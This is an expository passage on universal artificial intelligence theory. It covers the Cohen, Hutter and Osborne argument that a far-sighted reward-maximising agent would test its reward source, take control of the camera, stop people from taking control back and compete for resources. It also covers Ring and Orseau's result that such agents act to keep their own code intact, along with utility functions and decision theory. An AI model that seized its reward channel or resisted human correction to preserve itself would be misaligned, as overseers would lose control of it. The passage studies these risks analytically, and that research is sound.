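1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its world, so it considers both.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. The experiment costs little, whichever hypothesis is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
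6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents, if winning is possible at all.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent tries the experiment and learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees. It can then get more reward by controlling the camera than by improving the world. The last two imply that it can probably take control and prevent people from taking it back. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne add that more resources could always make the agent's control of the reward slightly more secure, which would bring it into conflict with people who need the same resources.

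The agent would run the experiment even if it thought the camera hypothesis very unlikely. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 cycles left, and it loses one whole cycle's reward by experimenting. If the camera is what counts, the agent gains 0.4 in each later cycle, or about 400 in all. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 0.15 per cent. Under the universal prior, the agent would still try it if the camera hypothesis's program were about nine bits longer than its rival's.

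The fourth assumption is easier to doubt. In the stay/jump pair, AIXI never jumps because it cannot undo the jump, and an agent that expected an irreversible punishment for touching the camera might never touch it. An agent that values only the next reward also has less reason to try to control later ones. The argument therefore applies best to agents that plan far ahead and can experiment safely, and these agents also tend to have a high Υ.

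### Utility functions in place of reward

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite this argument as a reason to look beyond reward. Their version of AIXI keeps the universal prior, but its designer chooses a utility function that gives a number to every possible history, so the environment needs to send only observations. Hibbard, Orseau and others had proposed particular utility functions for agents like AIXI, and Wyeth and Hutter develop a general theory that covers them.

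They require the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history nearly settles its utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy. In their example, the agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first cycle in which it presses a button. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more cycle is always better. This environment stays within Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward, so their framework includes environments with no best agent. With some reference machines, the highest possible Υ may likewise be a limit that agents can approach but never reach.

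Another difficulty is that some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Many theorists interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next, and they consider an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

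Whether the end of an interaction is interpreted as death or as ignorance can change which action is better. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards in cycle t are multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. If the end means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the lowest possible reward is 1, the worst continuation still gives 1 per cycle, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same values, because the worst continuation gives no reward.

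A more general utility function doesn't by itself solve the delusion box problem, because the utility still depends on the agent's actions and observations, as it does for Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent. In 2012, Hibbard proposed defining utility on the agent's model of the environment instead of on its observations. A robot with an accurate model would know that the kitchen behind the photograph is still dirty. However, someone would then have to specify what counts as a clean kitchen in a model the agent hasn't learned yet.

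### When the agent is part of its world

Legg and Hutter keep the agent and the environment strictly separate, so nothing in the environment can change the agent's rule for choosing actions. But a real robot is a physical object in the world it learns about. Its processor can overheat, somebody can rewrite its program, and events continue while it computes its next action.

In the second part of their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and change the agent's code. They conclude that, under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves as if its only aim were to keep its code intact, because a damaged version might stop collecting reward.

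Orseau and Ring then proposed a measure for agents of this kind in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). The designers place a program of limited length in the world, which then runs it and may slow it down, alter it or delete it. They score the program by the expected utility of everything that follows, according to their own utility function and beliefs about the world. The score therefore accounts for computation time and damage automatically. Tampering with a reward signal does not raise the score unless the designers value the result. But the score depends on one group's aims and beliefs, so it is less universal than Υ.

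One way to make AIXI part of its world is to have it predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter study a version like this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They formalise the failures commonly attributed to AIXI and prove that they occur. Predicting its own actions could cause an agent trouble. If it has always turned left, for example, it may become almost certain that it will do so again. Its prediction of what would follow a right turn then depends on hypotheses in which it does something very unlikely, such as the hypothesis that it turns right only when it is broken. It may then avoid turning right because of what it believes about broken agents.

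*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops the same idea for worlds with several agents. Its agents consider possible "universes", each describing the agent and everything around it. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. The agents give more weight to simpler universes, and a universe with two similar agents tends to have a shorter description than one with two different agents, because the two can share much of the same program. The agents therefore expect some similarity from the start.

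The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, defecting always earns more. But if it believes that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability q, cooperating has an expected reward of 3q and defecting has q + 5(1 − q). It should then cooperate if q is above 5/7, as it is when the agent plays against an exact copy of itself.

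This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against a copy, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

An agent scores higher on Υ by defecting in a single-round prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous choices, even if the other player is a copy of a particular agent. A Legg-Hutter environment is a fixed rule that doesn't change with the agent under test, so the copy stays the same when another agent takes the test. The copy's move is therefore independent of the tested agent's.
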